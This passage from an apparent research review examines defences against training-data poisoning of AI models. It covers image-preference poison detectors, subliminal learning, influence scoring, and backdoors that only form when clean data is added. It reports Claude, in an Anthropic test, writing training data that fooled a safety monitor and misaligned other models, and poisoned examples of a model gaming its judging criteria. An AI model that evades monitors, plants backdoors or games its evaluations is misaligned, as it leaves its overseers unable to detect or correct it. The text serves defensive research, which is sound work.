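Duan and colleagues then tried six detectors. One was Mahalanobis distance, which is an example's distance from the mean after whitening. Another was Isolation Forest, which measures how quickly random splits of the data isolate an example. The last two used a reward model trained only on clean pairs, and flagged a pair if the preferred image scored low or only slightly higher than the other image.

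| Detector | What it examines | AUROC | Poison caught at a 1% false positive rate | Poison caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Preferred image | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Isolation Forest | Preferred image | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Difference between the images | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Isolation Forest | Difference between the images | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
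| Clean reward model | Score of the preferred image | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Clean reward model | Gap between the scores | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

The AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of poison caught against the false positive rate as the cutoff loosens. It is therefore the average share of poison caught over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. It is also the chance that a random poisoned pair scores higher than a random clean one.

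False positive rates below 5% make up only a twentieth of that average, and the first detector's results there contribute about 0.006 to its AUROC. To reach 0.808, it must catch an average of about 84% of the poison at false positive rates above 5%. Most of its apparent strength therefore comes from cutoffs that would delete a large part of the clean data.

The clean dataset had 44,900 pairs, so 2% poison is about 900 pairs. At a 1% false positive rate, the best detector would flag about 58 poisoned pairs and 449 clean ones, so 11% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned. Deleting all the flagged pairs would reduce contamination only from 2.0% to 1.9%. The loosest cutoff in the table would reduce it to 1.6%. In a separate test on one concept, using poison whose labels the attacker controlled, the reward model's bias was greatest at 1.5% contamination.

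A defender who knows the same detector's false positive rate precisely might still be able to tell that the dataset contains poison. At the 5% cutoff, the detector would flag about 2,460 pairs, compared with 2,290, give or take 47, in a clean dataset of the same size.

The AUROC of 0.808 may also be too favourable. Duan and colleagues point out that the poisoned images in this test came from one image generator and the clean ones from 18, so the detector may partly have been detecting the generator. They did not test spectral signatures or robust covariance scores because, they say, these methods assume mislabelled poison. But SPECTRE did remove correctly labelled poison from image classifiers, so how well it would perform here is still unknown.

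### Traits hidden in unrelated data

The BadReward images at least had unusual representations that a detector could look for. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which training data may have no visible connection to the behaviour a model learns from it. A teacher model with some trait generates data about something else, and a student model trained on that data acquires the trait.

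*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud's group told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. The researchers filtered out any reference to the trait, but student models trained on the lists still named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers passed on misalignment in the same way.

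Gisler and colleagues tested whether the effect still occurs in ordinary sentences whose meaning is fixed. They gave teachers sentences to paraphrase and used a language model to reject any paraphrase that changed the meaning. For unrelated sentences, such as descriptions of microscopes, a dolphin-loving teacher raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 points compared with a neutral teacher. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the rise was still 18.1 points. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

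A reviewer who reads these paraphrases one at a time won't find the poison, because each accurately paraphrases a harmless sentence. Such a review wrongly assumes that an example's meaning determines what it teaches. Word lists have the same problem. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a test that removed the terms on a standard blocklist from the training loss. Five toxic tokens on the list still became at least 1,000 times as probable in the student, although the researchers had picked tokens whose related words were mostly missing from the list.

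### Scoring examples by their influence

A defender who can't rely on meaning could instead estimate how much each example contributes to the unwanted behaviour. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested this on number sequences, using three models and three animals for each. Their best method, EK-FAC, approximates the influence score

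∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(q).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on a training example z, and ∇L(q) is the gradient of the loss on a response q that shows the trait. The matrix H describes the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. A high score predicts that training on z makes q more likely. The defender must already know the unwanted behaviour to write q.

To measure how good the ranking was, Weckbecker and colleagues trained one model on the highest-scoring tenth of the data and another on the lowest-scoring tenth. They compared the difference between the two models with the effect of training on all the data. When they ranked individual tokens with EK-FAC, the difference was between 0.25 and 1.30 times the full effect in all nine combinations of model and animal. When they ranked whole examples, the difference was indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine.

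Their explanation is that a few tokens scattered over many examples carry the signal, so averaging over an example's tokens loses part of it. If every list of numbers contains about as many of these tokens, all the lists are about equally responsible, and no ranking of whole examples can separate them. All the data also came from the biased teacher, so ε equals 1 and a robust estimator has no clean majority to rely on.

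Changing how the student model trains may work better than searching for bad examples. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that liminal training, a modified training procedure, substantially reduced the transfer of traits in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and kept most of the gains on the intended task. It did better than paraphrasing the data or freezing some layers. Stronger regularisation suppressed traits more but also limited what the student learned. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method, STIFLE, that discovers subliminal traits without supervision and prevents their transfer without harming task performance. The experiments concern animal preferences, so they don't show how STIFLE would handle an attacker who knows the method.

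### Data that passed a safety screen

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic tested data designed to get past a particular detector, which the number sequences were not. They asked a version of Claude, the company's language model, to write training data that would get past a safety monitor resembling those Anthropic uses in production and would make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded after enough attempts.

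According to the news report *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* (Voss, 2026), the monitor judged each example separately, and the harm appeared only after training on the whole dataset. Two larger models also became misaligned when trained on the data. These results contradict the assumption that a dataset is safe if nearly all its examples look safe individually.

A detector's measured catch rate is also misleading when an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose a detector catches 99% of poisoned datasets and the attempts are independent. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and an attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

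Balcells Obeso and colleagues call the test deliberately one-sided. An outside contributor would usually have no copy of the monitor to practise against, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. The experiment shows that an automated search can find such data, but it doesn't measure how often a real attack would succeed.

### Poison that clean data strengthens

Even training a model on a suspicious batch of data and testing the result can miss poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned examples that had little effect alone but created a backdoor when combined with clean data.

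In the main experiment, a teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that contained the name Michael. None of the lists contained a German word. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, never answered in German after training on these lists alone. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists that the original model had written for other users, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poison alone did not produce the effect.

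The table shows the same pattern in other settings. In the third, the poisoned examples show a model gaming the criteria used to judge its work, under a system prompt that openly asks it to. Developers use such prompts, called inoculation prompts, to discourage the behaviour when no prompt asks for it.

| Setting | Behaviour measured when the trigger is present | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
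| Number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated bird names | Speaks as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gaming the criteria | Gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits | Classifies other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The bird and digit experiments used no teacher model, so the effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression on two features, one for the task and one for the trigger. The two always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model can attribute the trait to either. Regularisation favours the task because it is the larger feature and needs a smaller coefficient. An ordinary question that mentions Michael doesn't involve the number task, so the trait doesn't appear. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so they lead the model to attribute the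 trait to the trigger instead.

If nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n꜀ the number of clean ones, the fraction of the trait that appears on ordinary questions containing the trigger is

L = 1 / [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)].

The number q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data with the same task. The constants a and c measure how strongly regularisation resists using the task and the trigger, respectively, and a is much smaller than c. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples with the same task raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated examples leaves it at 0.03.

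The experiments mostly agree with this account. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced German answers to zero. But in the experiment on gaming the criteria, one general instruction dataset still raised misalignment from 6.7% to 9.7%.

In the German experiment, adding clean data reduced ε from 100% to 4.8% and created the backdoor. This contradicts the usual expectation that diluting poison either weakens it or makes no difference. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, extra clean data had almost no effect on the backdoor. In earlier work on subliminal learning without a trigger, which Clarke and colleagues cite, taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated the transfer.

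This means an example's harmfulness can depend on the rest of the dataset, which a score computed from one example and a fixed model can't take into account. Deleting most of the poison may not be enough either. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B began to learn the trait from about 500 poisoned ones, the number left if a filter removed 90% of the original 5,000.

The language experiments used two small models, mostly trained with LoRA. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to that training method. Clarke and colleagues also saw the German trait when they trained all the weights of their other model, but in most of those runs it disappeared later in training.

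### Costs of stealth

Hiding poison can make an attack less effective or harder to carry out. Qi and colleagues found that making poisoned data harder to separate from clean data tends to lower a backdoor's success rate, although they offset most of the loss.

BadReward requires more knowledge than a simple label flip. The attacker must know the reward model's design and have a copy of its image encoder, or of the target model's own encoder if the developer trains with DPO. The attack also failed for anime-style cats on one of the two image models, where they appeared in 2% of images after training with a reward model and 16% after DPO. Duan and colleagues suggest that the model rarely produced such images in the first place, so training had little to reinforce.

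Subliminal learning has worked mostly when the teacher and student share the same base model. Gisler and colleagues describe the evidence for transfer between different models as mixed. A developer could therefore reduce the risk by not training a model on data generated by another model with the same base, but this would rule out a common way of producing training data.

### Combining detectors

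Detectors that rest on different assumptions could catch poison that the others miss, but combining weak ones may achieve little. Suppose a defender flags every pair that either the Mahalanobis detector or the reward-score detector flags, with each detector set to a 1% false positive rate. If their errors are independent, together they would catch 9.2% of the BadReward poison at a 2% false positive rate. The Mahalanobis detector alone would catch about 11% at that rate, judging by the two points in the table.

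A filter on the finished model's output uses different information from either detector. Duan and colleagues tested Q16, a filter for inappropriate images, on the poisoned models. It blocked 149 of the 159 images with blood, which reduced the attack's success from 62% to 4%. But it also blocked 43 images without blood, so it rejected three-quarters of all the images in that test. For the other five concepts, such as strawberries and eyeglasses, it made almost no difference, because the images weren't inappropriate. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument about triggers applies to these concepts too, since nothing about a strawberry shows that an attacker planted it.

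Behavioural tests also have to include the prompts that trigger the bad behaviour. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment on gaming the criteria, the poisoned model gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time under an ordinary system prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model under the inoculation prompt. Only a test with the inoculation prompt, or one resembling it, would have revealed the problem. The developer knows that prompt and can test it, but wouldn't know an outside attacker's trigger.

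Some evidence from subliminal learning suggests that different methods detect different signals. In one of Weckbecker and colleagues' tests, the top 10% of tokens ranked by EK-FAC included only 20% of those a second method had identified, although training on either set passed on much of the trait. They did not measure how well the two methods work together.

### Controlling where data comes from

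As with annotators, a defender who knows where each example came from can judge each source as a whole. Suppose every example from one contributor is 1.05 times as likely under the poison distribution as under the clean one. By the formula for a single example, one example raises the chance of poison from 0.5% to 0.52%. For 200 independent examples from that contributor, the combined ratio is about 17,000, and the chance that the contributor is corrupt rises to 99%. This calculation assumes that the defender knows both distributions, which is rarely true.

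For data written by a model, Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model produced each example and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. For example, questioning a teacher model with a strong preference for dolphins will reveal that preference, even if its paraphrases don't. Gisler and colleagues did not test this safeguard, and it would fail if the trait appeared only in response to an unknown trigger.

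Information about an example's source can also create a trigger if the model sees it during training. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a student model that learns from several specialised models, one of which has an unwanted trait. The student might display the trait only in that model's domain. They propose removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as templates and tags, before mixing the data. A developer could still record each example's source separately for auditing.

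Their experiments offer indirect support. Removing the names from all the prompts, poisoned and clean, reduced the rate of German answers to zero in all nine settings, including some where it had been above 90%. But they knew that the name was the trigger. A defender can standardise a template without knowing whether it is a trigger, but can't remove every topic or writing style that differs between sources.
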